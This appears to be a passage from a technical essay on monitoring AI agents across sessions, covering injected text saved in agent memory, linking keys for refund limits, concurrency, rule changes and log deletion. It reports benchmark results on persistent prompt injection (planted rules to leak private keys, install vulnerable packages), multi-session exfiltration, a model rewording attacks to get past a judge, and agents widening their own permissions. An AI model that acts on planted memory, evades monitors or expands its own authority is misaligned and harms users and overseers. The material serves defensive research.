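Unlike compaction, which removes text from an agent's context, persistent memory adds text that nothing in the current session produced. Suppose that on Monday the support agent reads an email claiming that refunds on this case should go to a different bank account, and saves the claim as a note. On Tuesday it loads the note, gets an approval and sends 250 euros to the wrong account. Tuesday's trace contains an approval followed by a refund, so R1 ("each refund has an unused earlier approval") holds, but the trace doesn't show where the account number came from.

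### Write, survive, read

The bad account number reaches Tuesday in three steps. One session writes it to a store, the store keeps it after the session ends, and a later session reads it and acts on it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, describe these steps formally. Their term for everything that outlives a session and that later sessions can access is the persistent system state. At each step, the software assembles the model's context from four inputs:

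context = A(I, H, p, q)

Here I stands for the developer's instructions, H for the history of the current session, q for the current input, and p for the part of the persistent state that the software accesses at that step. A is the procedure that combines them.

A trace of tool calls covers most of H, but the note about the bank account enters through p. If the software loads the note by default (unconditional incorporation), the agent makes no tool call and the trace has no event for it. If incorporation is conditional, the agent has to search its memory or open a file, so the trace contains an event. But the result looks like any other data unless the software recorded who wrote the entry and when.

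| Carrier | How it returns in a later session | What a trace of tool calls shows |
|---|---|---|
| Memory notes | the software loads them, or the agent searches for them | nothing, or a search |
| Instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code | the software loads them at the start | nothing |
| Retrieval store, which finds texts similar in meaning to a query | the software or the agent queries it | at most a query |
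| Workspace files | the agent opens them | a file being read |
| Databases and application records | a tool looks them up | an ordinary lookup |
| Scheduled jobs | they start a session at a set time | a session without a user's request |

Joining Monday's trace to Tuesday's helps only if Monday's trace recorded the agent writing the note to memory. Carrying the monitor's state forward doesn't help, because the monitor can discard the note. Under R1 to R4, Monday's history is equivalent with or without the note, even though the note changes what the agent does next.

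### How often planted text survives and takes effect

Prompt injection is text that an outsider places where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Four preprints from 2026 measure what happens when such text is saved in an agent's memory store.

Xie and colleagues built a benchmark of 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. In each case, the agent receives the attacker's text and may save something. The software then deletes the conversation, keeps the stored state and starts a new session with a harmless request. Each of the first three columns in the table shows what share of the cases that passed the previous step also passed this one.

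| Model and domain | Written | Read back | Acted on | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, shopping | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shopping | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, shopping | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |
| Average of five models, all domains | 77.4% | 86.3% | 64.6% | 41.9% |

GLM-5.1 usually didn't save the text, but it acted on the text every time it had saved it and read it back. Llama-3.1-8B saved almost everything and then often ignored it. Stores with unconditional incorporation returned the entry every time. Conditional stores returned it about half the time, and most of the misses happened because the agent never ran a search. These misses offer little protection, since the entry stays in the store and another session may search for it. The benchmark tests only one later session.

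False facts took effect in 73.6% of cases, changed actions in 35.5% and changed preferences in only 6.8%. A false fact may change only the agent's answer to the user, and a rule about tool calls can't detect that.

Xie and colleagues also ran four programs that screen text for prompt injection. The programs flagged between 0% and 14.8% of cases in the first session and between 0.4% and 36.2% in the second, but the second test covered only cases in which the agent had saved the text and read it back.

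*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether anyone would notice such a violation. In one example, an expense record and an imported note name different companies as the recipient of a reimbursement. The agent saves the note's version as a rule. After the researchers remove the note, the user asks for an ordinary expense summary, and the agent delivers a complete one with the wrong recipient.

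The benchmark has 288 such two-session cases. The researchers ran each case three times on the agents OpenClaw and Claude Code, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying models. In 192 of the cases, the rule arrived in outside content rather than in an instruction to the agent. When the agent had saved such a rule, it adopted the attacker's choice in the later session in 59% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent and model. On average, in 55.71% of these runs the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the user's task and did nothing that looked abnormal. A reviewer who checked only whether the task was finished and the run looked normal would have approved them.

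These rates leave out the runs in which the agent didn't save the rule. If those count as failed attacks, the attacker's choice prevailed in 1,305 of 2,304 runs, or 57%. This figure is probably still higher than an attacker could expect in practice, because the first session's task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and a follow-up message gave it a second chance to save one. GPT-5 judged all the results, including those of the agents that ran on GPT-5.

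In a separate test with Claude Code, Wang and colleagues inserted four unrelated business sessions between the exposure and the later task. Among runs in which the agent had initially saved the rule, adoption fell only from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini.

### Refusing a rule without removing it

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) started with harmful rules already in the agent's files. They report that outside content rarely caused an agent to overwrite these files in initial trials, which they didn't develop into a full experiment. In Xie and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, agents wrote the text to memory in 77.4% of cases. The difference suggests that whether an agent writes the text depends heavily on the agent software and on how the test presents the text.

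The rules told the agent to print the user's private key from new program files, to install an outdated software package with known security flaws, or to recommend a particular credit card. The team tested Claude Code with two Claude models and OpenAI's Codex with two GPT models. Each sequence was a task that could trigger the rule, an unrelated task, and another task that could trigger it. The table averages over the three rules, with ten trials for each.

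| Model | Tasks in which the agent followed the rule | Sequences after which the rule was still stored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Opus 4.7 never followed the rules about the private key and the credit card, but it usually left them in place. In one example, it identified the credit card rule as a probable injection and asked the user whether to delete it. It is reasonable to be cautious about editing someone else's files, but this leaves the rule in place for the next session, which may run on a weaker model. Someone reviewing a log of only the agent's actions would see a successful defence and miss the rule that remains.

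Some rules also spread to other files. Haiku 4.5 followed the private key rule in 60% of first tasks and in all second tasks. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the program file from the first task, which already contained the harmful code and made it look like normal practice. GPT-5.2 copied the instruction to install the outdated package into AGENTS.md, which Codex loads in every session. The instruction had come from a file that the agent reads only when it seems relevant. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, so a count of successful attacks would not show that the instruction now reached later sessions more reliably.

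How often a planted instruction takes effect also depends on the form in which an agent stores its experience. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. When memory kept the raw history, planted instructions took effect in about 77% of later rounds. The rate was about 12% when the agent stored its own reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons. Rewriting can thus remove a planted instruction for the same reason that compaction can remove a legitimate one.

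In a memory that holds only the most recent text, ordinary injections disappeared once newer text pushed them out. The team's own injection lasted through all 20 later rounds because it led the agent to bring it back into its context each time. An expiry date that restarts whenever an agent rewrites an entry would therefore not remove this injection. The attack left about 240 copies in a retrieval store of 3,000 entries, but that was after 300 rounds of exposure, far more than a single bad webpage would cause.

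### The same mechanism without an attacker

A stored entry doesn't have to be malicious to cause a violation. It may have been correct when the agent wrote it.

Suppose a manager approves any further refund on the case until Monday evening, and the agent notes "manager has approved further refunds". On Tuesday the agent loads the note and refunds 250 euros. A monitor that carries R1's state forward records only that an approval exists, because R1 contains no expiry. The agent would need the approval's end date, which is missing from the note.

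Similarly, an agent can use a customer's data after she withdraws consent without violating R4 ("nobody reads the profile after the customer has withdrawn consent"). Before the customer withdraws consent on Monday, the agent reads her profile and saves a short description of her. On Tuesday it loads the description. This doesn't produce a "read profile" event, so R4 holds even on the joined trace.

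A stale fact can lead an agent to break R2, the 500-euro limit. If another session has paid out more since Monday, an agent that relies on Monday's note of the total can refund too much, just as a monitor with an outdated total can allow too much. A monitor with the current total would block the refund, but the agent may already have promised it to the customer.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with persistent state. It counts permissions, credentials and consent as state, along with memories. One of the six properties it tracks is authority, meaning what permits an item of state to influence an action. Authority appears in only 72 of the works, the fewest for any of the six properties. Of the 435 works, 269 deal with retrieving state and 27 with any way of undoing decisions that bad state has affected.

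The counts depend on judgement, since a second person coding a sample agreed with the first on 74% of the labels for these properties. But the team aimed most of its searches at work on permissions, deletion and related topics, so the share of such work in the whole field may be even smaller.

Deletion is difficult because agents derive new entries from old ones. Ding and colleagues cite the benchmark MEME, which tests whether changing or removing an entry also updates the entries that depend on it. Memory systems scored 3% and 1% on two of its tasks. For the support agent, deleting the profile may therefore leave the description in place. The survey also cites work on agents whose permissions grow through routine use. After a user approves a series of small refunds, the agent may save "this user always approves" and stop asking for approval.

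The four injection studies show that a stored entry can change an agent's later action. None of them measures how often agents act on permissions that have lapsed, how often ordinary entries go out of date, or how often an agent checks an entry before relying on it.

### Making memory part of the trace

To check any of this, a monitor needs events for writing, loading, changing and deleting entries. Xie and colleagues detected writes by comparing the stored state before and after a session and by reading the log of write tools. They detected reads from records of what had entered the model's context. This information is therefore available, at least in a test environment. The software also has to record automatic loading, because the entries that most reliably carry a violation into the next session are loaded that way and would otherwise leave no loading event.

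Each memory event should identify the entry and its version, and each entry should carry its origin and date. The twelve-field record that Kekatos and colleagues propose already has fields for an action's source and approval. For memory, the origin must also pass from an entry to everything derived from it. The description of the customer would then carry the label "from profile", and the company could extend R4 to

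G(withdraw → ¬F(read ∨ load_derived))

where "load_derived" means that an entry derived from the profile enters the agent's context. If the agent writes the description into a workspace file instead of its memory, the file needs the label too.

Errors are also harder to correct when a memory doesn't record its source. Ding and colleagues report that in the RECLAIM evaluation, a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but lost its source was worse than an empty one, because the agent held on to the conclusion and couldn't correct it. Saving the source first solved the problem in that test.

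Permissions need stricter treatment than facts. At the start of Tuesday's session, the software should get the current permissions from the company's consent register and approval system, not from Monday's notes. It should check them again directly before a sensitive call, since a customer can withdraw consent mid-session. Ding and colleagues propose a test protocol whose events include permission epochs, which can be thought of as numbered periods during which the permissions stay the same. If consent was valid in epoch 4 and its withdrawal starts epoch 5, a later call that relies on the consent from epoch 4 fails the check. So far they have run this protocol only as a pilot.

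### What PerMIT proves

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mainly from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, goes further and restricts how stored text can reach the agent. PerMIT treats as trusted only what the user has typed and what somebody has confirmed at a checkpoint called the gate. Everything else, including every tool result, enters memory as untrusted, and summaries of it remain untrusted. The agent can't read untrusted text. It receives a reference to the text, called a handle, and a separate model without tools searches the untrusted store on its behalf. When the agent wants to use a handle in a tool call, the gate displays the exact text and the name of the tool, and the call proceeds only after confirmation.

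In the example, the email's account number would enter memory as untrusted on Monday. On Tuesday, the agent could refund money to that account only after someone had seen the number and confirmed it for the refund tool.

The team proves two theorems about this design. The first, Action Integrity, covers the arguments of sensitive tools. Each one is either a value that the user typed or a value that the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool, during the call or earlier. This is a rule about order. For every value v and every sensitive tool t, it amounts to

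G(call(t, v) → O(typed(v) ∨ confirm(v, t)))

with O for "once". Unlike R1, it lets one confirmation cover any number of calls. If the user has confirmed "300 euros" for the refund tool, the agent can refund that amount twice and exceed R2's limit without another question. Jiang and colleagues point out that a confirmation isn't tied to a time, a task, a purpose or the other arguments of the call. An approval that lapsed months ago therefore still counts. The agent may also combine an amount confirmed for one customer with an account confirmed for another.

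The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs that start from the same trusted memory and history and have the same typed inputs, random choices and schedule. Their untrusted content can differ in any way. If the gate displays the same things and records the same decisions in both runs, the agent performs the same operations, makes the same tool calls and gives the same replies. Hidden text can therefore affect the agent's behavior only through what the gate shows.

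Both theorems assume that labels match the true source of each entry, that nobody alters stored entries and that the gate displays them faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever confirms a value intends it for that tool. This assumption fails if a person clicks "yes" without reading or a language model makes a mistake. Neither theorem covers information that leaks through timing.

Jiang and colleagues checked the central part of both proofs in Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. This rules out gaps in that part of the reasoning about the model, but it doesn't show that a company's software behaves like the model. The check covers only the case of a single user. The results on memory shared between users, and the full treatment of confirmations in batches, are proved only on paper. The Lean files are available on request until publication.

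In tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that wait in memory for a later session, no attack succeeded when a language model decided what the gate accepted. When the gate accepted everything, up to 10% succeeded. Without a defence, the rate reached 80% for one model with a retrieval store but was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every configuration, so the benchmark can't show any benefit for that model. The gate also reduced usefulness. The average score across seven abilities was between 86% and 96% when the gate always decided correctly, and between 50% and 90% when language models made the decisions. The team hasn't yet tested attackers who adapt their text to the model at the gate.

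### Can a rule about order rule out influence?

Action Integrity is a property of single traces, so a monitor with the right events can check it, but Reasoning Integrity is not a property of single traces under any choice of events.

Suppose a stored note from an outside source reads either "urgent" or "routine", and the agent that loads it either issues a refund or declines, which makes four possible traces. An agent that always refunds and one that always declines are both uninfluenced by the note, and together they can produce all four traces. A rule that judges each trace separately and accepts both agents must therefore allow all four. That rule also accepts a third agent, which refunds if the note reads "urgent" and declines if it reads "routine". The note completely determines what this agent does, but the rule accepts it because each of its traces could have come from one of the first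 two agents.

Computer scientists call a requirement that compares several runs a hyperproperty. A rule on single traces can only approximate it by forbidding more than necessary, for instance by requiring a new confirmation before any refund once the agent has loaded outside text:

G(refund → ¬(¬confirm S external))

This rule has the same form as the earlier one about renewed consent, with S for "since". It stops the third agent from refunding based only on the note, but it also stops the agent that always refunds, which did nothing wrong. If the note instead leads the agent to decline a refund that the customer is owed, the rule doesn't address that harm, because declining adds no refund to the trace.

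The rule must also apply across sessions. If the agent loads the note on Tuesday and saves its own summary, the monitor has to treat that summary as outside text on Wednesday. Over many sessions, most of the store may come to be labeled as outside text, and the agent will then need confirmation for nearly everything it does. People who have to confirm everything are likely to read less carefully, which weakens the assumption behind Action Integrity.

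A company can still test for influence directly by running the same session many times with and without the stored entry. MemHarmBench includes such a comparison, using Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5. In the first session, the agent viewed a shopping page with either a harmless image or one containing a request to remember a preference for the worst offer. In the second session, it ranked the offers without access to the page. It put the worst offer first in 40.0% of runs after the manipulated image and in 2.5% after the harmless one, a difference visible only across many runs.

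In six of the runs with the manipulated image, the agent made the choice the attacker wanted even though the judge had found no saved rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that the check missed something or that the influence reached the agent in another way. These choices may also have been due to chance, since the agent occasionally made the same choice after the harmless image.

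## What must be kept for a rule to hold over many sessions?

To carry R2's total from Monday to Tuesday, a monitor has to look up the right total by a linking key, such as a session or customer number. R2's wording leaves open whether its cap applies to a session, an agent, an employee or a customer.

### Choosing the linking key

Suppose the support agent makes three refunds this week. Ada is the customer from the running example, and Ben is a stranger to her.

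| Refund | Session | Approved by | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 euros | Monday | Kim | Ada |
| 250 euros | Tuesday morning | Lee | Ada |
| 220 euros | Tuesday afternoon | Kim | Ben |

The total depends on the key:

| Linking key | Totals in euros | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 300, 250 and 220 | holds |
| Agent | 770 | fails |
| Employee | 520 (Kim), 250 (Lee) | fails for Kim |
| Customer | 550 (Ada), 220 (Ben) | fails for Ada |

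If the company means a limit per customer, the session is too narrow a key because it splits Ada's refunds and hides the breach. The agent is too broad a key because it adds up refunds to unrelated customers. The employee key raises a false alarm about Kim, whose two refunds went to different customers, and also misses the breach on Ada's refunds.

Existing products apply similar spending limits at different levels. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit limits costs per agent, while Omnigent can add up spending per session or per user per day.

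For R1, the errors are reversed. If the key is too broad, the monitor can count Kim's approval of Ben's refund as approval for one of Ada's and miss a violation. Ding and colleagues describe a similar failure, "cross-user leakage", in which one user's access rights reach another user's context through shared state. If the key is too narrow, the monitor raises false alarms, as it did when it restarted with each session.

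Each rule may therefore need its own key. R3 applies to a case, but R4 probably applies to a customer, because if she withdraws consent during one case, her profile should also be protected in the next.

Researchers in runtime monitoring formalise such keys as parameters of events. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011) describes how a program "slices" the trace by these parameters' values. To make Ada's slice, the program removes every event that carries another customer's number, then deletes Ada's number from the rest so that an ordinary checker can read them. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017) defines a trace as passing if every slice passes.

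An event without a customer number belongs to every slice. That makes sense for an event such as "payment system restarted", but a refund recorded without a number would count against every customer's limit. A database query that groups refunds by customer would not count that refund against any customer's limit.

Who supplies the key also matters. If the agent fills in the customer number, a mistake or a planted instruction can cause a refund to be counted under a different number with an empty total. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) presents a system for enforcing policies across many agents that avoids the related problem of relying on what agents report. It stores the relevant state outside the agents and collects evidence at points it controls, such as the wrappers around tools. Its rule-based decisions don't depend on claims supported only by information from an agent.

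### One person with several accounts

Suppose Ada has a second account under another email address, and Tuesday's 250 euros go there. If the account number is the key, the totals are 300 and 250 euros, and R2 seems to hold.

The company could link accounts that share a bank account or postal address, but different people, such as couples or flatmates, can share these too. Linking can also merge accounts that have nothing in common, as when one account shares an address with a second, which shares a payment card with a third. One compromise is to block refunds only when the links are reliable and send doubtful links to a person for review.

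The company may also discover the link between two accounts late, when each already has its own monitor state. This is easy to fix for R2, because the monitor can add 300 and 250, but it may be impossible to fix for R4. Suppose Ada withdrew consent through her first account, and the agent read her profile through the second. The saved states are "withdrawn" and "consent not withdrawn". R4 holds if the agent read the profile before she withdrew consent, and is broken if it did so afterwards. The states don't show the order, because neither monitor needed to store it.

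Such a merger would also require each monitor to store the times of the first withdrawal and the last reading. Undoing a wrong merger is harder still, because a total of 520 euros doesn't show how much each customer received. The smallest sufficient state is therefore enough only if the linking key is correct.

### The log, a selection or the state

A company can keep everything, a limited number of events that look important, or only the monitor state.

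| What the company keeps | Size | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | grows with every event | any question about recorded events, including new rules and corrections | costly, sensitive and hard to search for vague patterns |
| Bounded selection | fixed maximum | suspicious patterns that nobody has written as a formula | may drop the event that matters |
| Monitor state | often a few bits per rule | exact verdicts on the current rules | useless for most other questions |

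CSTM-Bench, a benchmark from April 2026, compares the first two with a judge that is given only one session at a time. The benchmark, introduced in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), is built around 26 types of attack spread over several sessions. In one, a user makes a series of requests that each look like ordinary work. The user asks a technical agent which data sources it can reach, has it read a configuration file, then has it summarise and encode the contents, and finally asks it to send the result to an outside address.

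The benchmark has two sets of 54 scenarios. Each set contains one attack of every type and 28 harmless scenarios, 14 of which deliberately resemble attacks, for instance by ending a long series of routine approvals with one more request. The three readers all use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and receive a short policy for the agent in question:

- The per-session judge reads each session separately and flags the scenario if any session breaks the policy.
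- The full-log reader receives all messages in chronological order.
- The selection reader receives at most 50 messages. To choose them, a program converts each message into a vector and measures its distance from examples of compliant messages. It keeps only unusually distant ones.

For the second set, Claude Opus 4.7 reworded the attack sessions that the judge had flagged. It had to keep details such as web addresses, file paths and tool names. It had up to six attempts per session to get past the judge, and succeeded with 90 of 113. The harmless scenarios are the same in both sets.

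| Reader | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, reworded set | False alarms, plain harmless | False alarms, attack-like harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Selection | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Recall, the share of attacks caught, falls by nearly half for the judge and the full-log reader and by about a quarter for the selection reader.

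Azarafrooz uses "precision" for 1 minus the false-alarm rate, which is 57% for the judge, 75% for the full log and 89% for the selection. Precision usually means the share of alarms that are justified, which on the reworded set is 54%, 65% and 86%. These shares would fall sharply in practice, because attacks make up almost half of the benchmark's scenarios but would be much rarer in real use. If one customer in a thousand were an attacker and the selection reader's error rates stayed the same, more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

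The judge's decline was partly by design, since Opus reworded the sessions to deceive it. The full-log reader's decline is more surprising, because its prompt never filled more than 15% of the context window, so it had every message available. It caught five of the twelve attacks that the judge missed, but missed six that the judge caught. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, meaning that a few suspicious sessions attract less attention when most of the log looks like authorised work.

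The selection reader's advantage is weaker evidence for a small memory than it seems. In the attack scenarios, the log contained only 22 to 40 messages, so the limit of 50 never applied. Any benefit must have come from leaving out ordinary messages, reordering the rest, or the separate prompt this reader received. Azarafrooz lists the effect of the prompt as an open question.

The sample is also small. On the reworded set, the selection and full-log readers differ on eight attacks, and the selection reader is correct on seven. If neither were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz, the sole author, works for the security company Intrinsec AI. He describes the results as directional and notes that the scenarios are synthetic, all readers come from one model family and nobody tuned the prompts.

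### Judging text and checking a rule

R2 doesn't have this problem with recall. If the events and the linking key are correct, a monitor that keeps a running total detects every breach, even when a thousand ordinary events come between two refunds.

A program that keeps only unusual events could miss a breach. Suppose the agent makes 51 refunds of 10 euros. No single refund looks suspicious, so the program might keep none of them, although together they exceed the 500-euro limit.

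A language model that reads messages can also be swayed by them. In some CSTM-Bench attacks, the attacker uses the last session to tell the reviewer that the earlier ones were part of an authorised security drill and to ask for the alert to be withdrawn. Such a message doesn't change R2's total, so an attacker would have to falsify a refund record or its customer number instead.

But many of the benchmark's attacks have no obvious formula. In a "mosaic" attack, someone asks many harmless questions and combines the answers to learn about the company's internal systems. A company can count lookups or forbid certain combinations, but it can't list in advance every set of answers that reveals too much. It makes sense to use exact monitors for rules people can write down and a language model to find other cases for human review.

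### Policies on Paths

The exact part needs a design that covers several agents at once. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose one with the subtitle "Policies on Paths". A path is the sequence of steps an agent takes on one task. Before each new step, a program called the policy engine evaluates every policy j as a function

πⱼ(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1].

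A is the agent, with its registered purpose, owner and risk class. P is the path so far, s* is the proposed step, and Σ is a state shared by all agents in the organisation. The result is the probability that the step would violate the policy. The same inputs must give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision.

Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of step. R2 also needs the total so far and the amount of the proposed refund. Its function returns 1 if their sum exceeds 500 euros, and 0 otherwise.

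For each task, the policy engine keeps a few values instead of rereading the whole path each time. These include the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has accessed, whether a person has given approval and how many steps the agent has taken. Kaptein and colleagues note that these values are enough for all their example policies. R1 would need a different value, because "a person has given approval" doesn't show whether a refund has already used that approval.

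*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) uses a similar state, in which the recorded sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall. But the state belongs to one session. If nobody carries it over, an agent could read confidential data on Monday, save a summary, and send it out on Tuesday in a session with no record of Monday's read.

Some rules depend on more than one path. In Kaptein and colleagues' example, a bank separates its advisory business from its trading business. An agent that has seen details of a pending deal must not involve the trading side. Two agents can together break this rule even if neither does anything forbidden on its own path, so the policy engine records in Σ which agents have accessed which side.

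R2 also needs the shared state, because a path ends when its task succeeds or fails, so Monday's refund isn't part of Tuesday's path. Kaptein and colleagues describe Σ as a ledger with entries for each active task. For R2, the company would have to add entries that are stored under the customer's number and kept after the task ends.

When several policies apply, the policy engine combines their results into

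v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

If every result is 0 or 1, v is 1 exactly when the step breaks at least one policy. With intermediate values, the formula treats the policies as independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined probability of 65%, even if the same file triggered all ten. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can together cause a block that no single policy would justify. In their implementation, the scores represent severity, because the data to calibrate them as probabilities don't exist yet.

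They also recommend blocking all steps if the policy engine is unavailable. The same should apply when a session can't load its saved state. Starting R2 at zero instead would give the customer a new 500-euro allowance whenever the database is down.

The framework is a proposal without experiments. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a vendor whose product is the reference implementation.

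### When sessions share a state at the same time

Kyvvu's product updates the shared state with a delay, so an agent may briefly work with an old version. Kaptein and colleagues warn that the product can therefore miss violations when many runs happen at once. They consider delayed updates adequate for most policies, but say the most sensitive ones may need strict consistency, which slows agents down because they have to coordinate.

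Two concurrent sessions that load the same total can together exceed R2's limit. Peng and Wu call this "stale authorization". In their example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits, and two agents each transfer 1 credit from different accounts. Both checks pass because each reads the team's total as 9, and the team ends up spending 11. Since the transfers change different accounts, a database that looks only for conflicting changes to accounts doesn't detect the problem.

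Their remedy, in a preprint, is a condition called policy-state serializability. However the sessions overlap, the result must match some order in which they act one at a time, with each action permitted under the state immediately before it. There are several ways to achieve this:

- A global lock lets only one session check and act at a time. This is safe, but all other customers have to wait, perhaps for hours if a manager's approval is pending.
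- A database transaction can combine the check with the payment. This works well for a fixed rule, but it moves the rule into the payment software, where policy staff can't easily review or change it.
- A reservation sets the money aside before the payment, so that no other session can spend it.
- A second check directly before the payment rejects it if the total has changed too much.

Human approval makes the problem worse because it takes time. Suppose the total is 300 euros, and the agent asks a manager to approve another 200. While she decides, a second session refunds 100. The request was within the limit when the agent made it, but the payment would now bring the total to 600. A second check would reject the payment after she had approved it. Reserving the 200 euros when the agent asks would keep her approval valid and reject the second session's refund instead. The stored state then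 has to include reservations as well as payments, and reservations must expire, or an abandoned session could block the customer's remaining allowance forever.

Peng and Wu report that their prototype, MasuGate, prevented stale authorizations that other setups missed, including in a procurement workflow with shared budgets and stock. That workflow was scripted and used no language model, so it tests how the state is coordinated but not how agents behave when the software rejects their actions.

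Sessions also need to update shared totals without overwriting each other's changes. Suppose two sessions each read a refund total of 100 euros and then refund another 200. If both store "300", the second entry overwrites the first, and the record is permanently 200 euros too low. If both store "add 200", the total is right once both updates have arrived, in either order. Until then, a session can still make a decision based on an old total.

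### When the rule changes

A case can stay open while the company changes its rules. If the company has kept the full log, it can start a new monitor and replay everything. Otherwise, it has to convert the old monitor's state into a state for the new rule. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) defines such a conversion as correct when the new monitor gives, from then on, exactly the verdicts it would have given if it had run from the start.

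In their example, an authority must notify people within 30 days of processing their data, and a new law shortens the deadline to 15 days. Monitoring can always switch to the new deadline, because the old monitor must already record how long ago the processing took place while a notification is outstanding, and that is enough to check the shorter deadline.

The reverse isn't guaranteed, because a monitor for the 15-day rule may store only that a notification is overdue, not whether the processing took place 20 or 29 days ago. Under a 30-day rule, the authority would have ten days left in the first case and one day in the second. R2's saved state is likewise always enough to apply a lower limit but, as described earlier, not always a higher one.

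When a rule is replaced by one of a different kind, it may be impossible to convert the old monitor's saved state for use with the new rule. Suppose the authority replaces the original rule with "after each notification, send the next one within 30 days". Take two histories without any data processing, one with a single notification on day 0 and the other with none. The old monitor is in the same state after both, because nobody was owed a notification. On day 31, however, the new rule fails for the first history and holds for the second, so no conversion of that saved state can give the correct verdict for both.

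In general, then, the change is possible exactly when any two histories that the old monitor treats as the same are also the same for the new one. Hublet and colleagues apply this test to "treelike" monitors, which store information for every part of a formula, as many existing tools do.

With such monitors, the wording of a rule matters. Suppose a company may contact customers who have ever consented by email or by phone. It can write the condition in two equivalent ways, with O for "once":

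- O email ∨ O phone
- O(email ∨ phone)

The first version makes the monitor store a separate answer for each form of consent, while the second makes it store only whether the customer has consented in either form. If the company later decides that consent by phone isn't enough, it can convert the first monitor's state to the new rule but not the second's. A company that expects such a change should write the rule in parts, though this takes a little more memory.

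Hublet and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether a conversion is possible for rules about the past, with or without time limits. For LTL with past operators, the memory the algorithm needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the formulas. With time limits in real-valued time, the worst case grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. They checked the definitions and the main reductions in the proof assistant Lean 4, but they don't provide a practical tool that performs the conversion.

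Their definition also applies a changed rule to past events, which a company may not want. If the limit in R2 falls to 250 euros on Tuesday, a monitor that behaves as if it had been running from the start reports a breach immediately, because the agent refunded 300 euros on Monday, when that was still allowed. The company might prefer to count only refunds from Tuesday onwards, or to accept old totals but forbid any further refund. Whoever changes a rule should therefore state which past events it covers. Kaptein and colleagues recommend recording which version of each policy was in force at every step, so that an auditor can judge each decision by the rules that applied at the time.

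### After the log has gone

Companies have good reasons to delete logs, which may contain messages, account numbers and whole customer profiles. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing logs in two tiers. The company would always keep information about its governance decisions and make it widely available for audits. It would store the content of each step under stricter controls and open it only to investigate an incident.

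Suppose the company goes further and deletes Monday's entire log, keeping only the monitor states: 300 euros refunded, no unused approval, closing owed, consent withdrawn. The company can still answer some questions on Tuesday morning.

| Question | Decidable from the saved states? |
|---|---|
| Would another refund of 150 euros break R2? | yes |
| Does Monday's total exceed a new limit of 200 euros? | yes |
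| May the agent read the profile? | yes |
| Did the agent make more than one refund? | no |
| On what date did the customer withdraw consent? | no |
| Did a manager really give the approval that the monitor counted? | no |

The test for changing a rule also determines which questions the company can still answer after deletion. It can answer a new question exactly when the answer is the same for every history that leads to the saved state. The company can run this test before it deletes anything, but only for questions it has thought of.

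Errors in the monitor are harder to plan for. Because Kekatos and colleagues still had the recordings, they could correct the fault that made "Slack" count as an approval. If they had kept only the state "approved", they could not have known which approvals were false. A compromise is to keep each event's name, time, amount and linking key but delete the messages. This would be enough to answer the first five questions in the table, but probably not the last.

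Monitor state can be personal data, because it links a customer to a refund total or a withdrawal of consent. If Ada asks the company to erase everything about her and the company deletes R4's state, the next monitor starts in "consent not withdrawn", and R4 no longer prevents an agent from reading any surviving copy of her profile. The company should delete the profile and everything derived from it before deleting the state, or keep a minimal record that her profile is off limits. Deleting R2's state also gives her a new allowance of 500 euros.

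As with ending a session, deletion is harmless for R1 and R3 once the agent has used every approval and closed every case, but it is never harmless for R2 and R4. Adding a time window can change this. If R2 allowed 500 euros in any 365 days, each refund would stop counting after a year, and the company could then delete its record. Until then, the monitor would have to store the date and amount of every refund, whereas the original rule needs only their total.

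## How should a subagent's run appear in its parent's trace?

A monitor with the right linking key and Monday's saved state can still miss the breach of R4 ("nobody reads the profile after the customer has withdrawn consent"), because a subagent, not the support agent, reads Ada's profile on Tuesday. The verdict depends on how the subagent's run appears in the parent's trace, and there are at least four ways to represent it.

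| Representation | R4 on the joined trace |
|---|---|
| One call and its result | holds |
| The child's events inserted at the call | fails |
| Calls matched with their returns | fails if the rule follows every event, holds if it skips the child's |
| Partial order of events | fails if news of the withdrawal had reached the child, otherwise holds |

### One call, or every event

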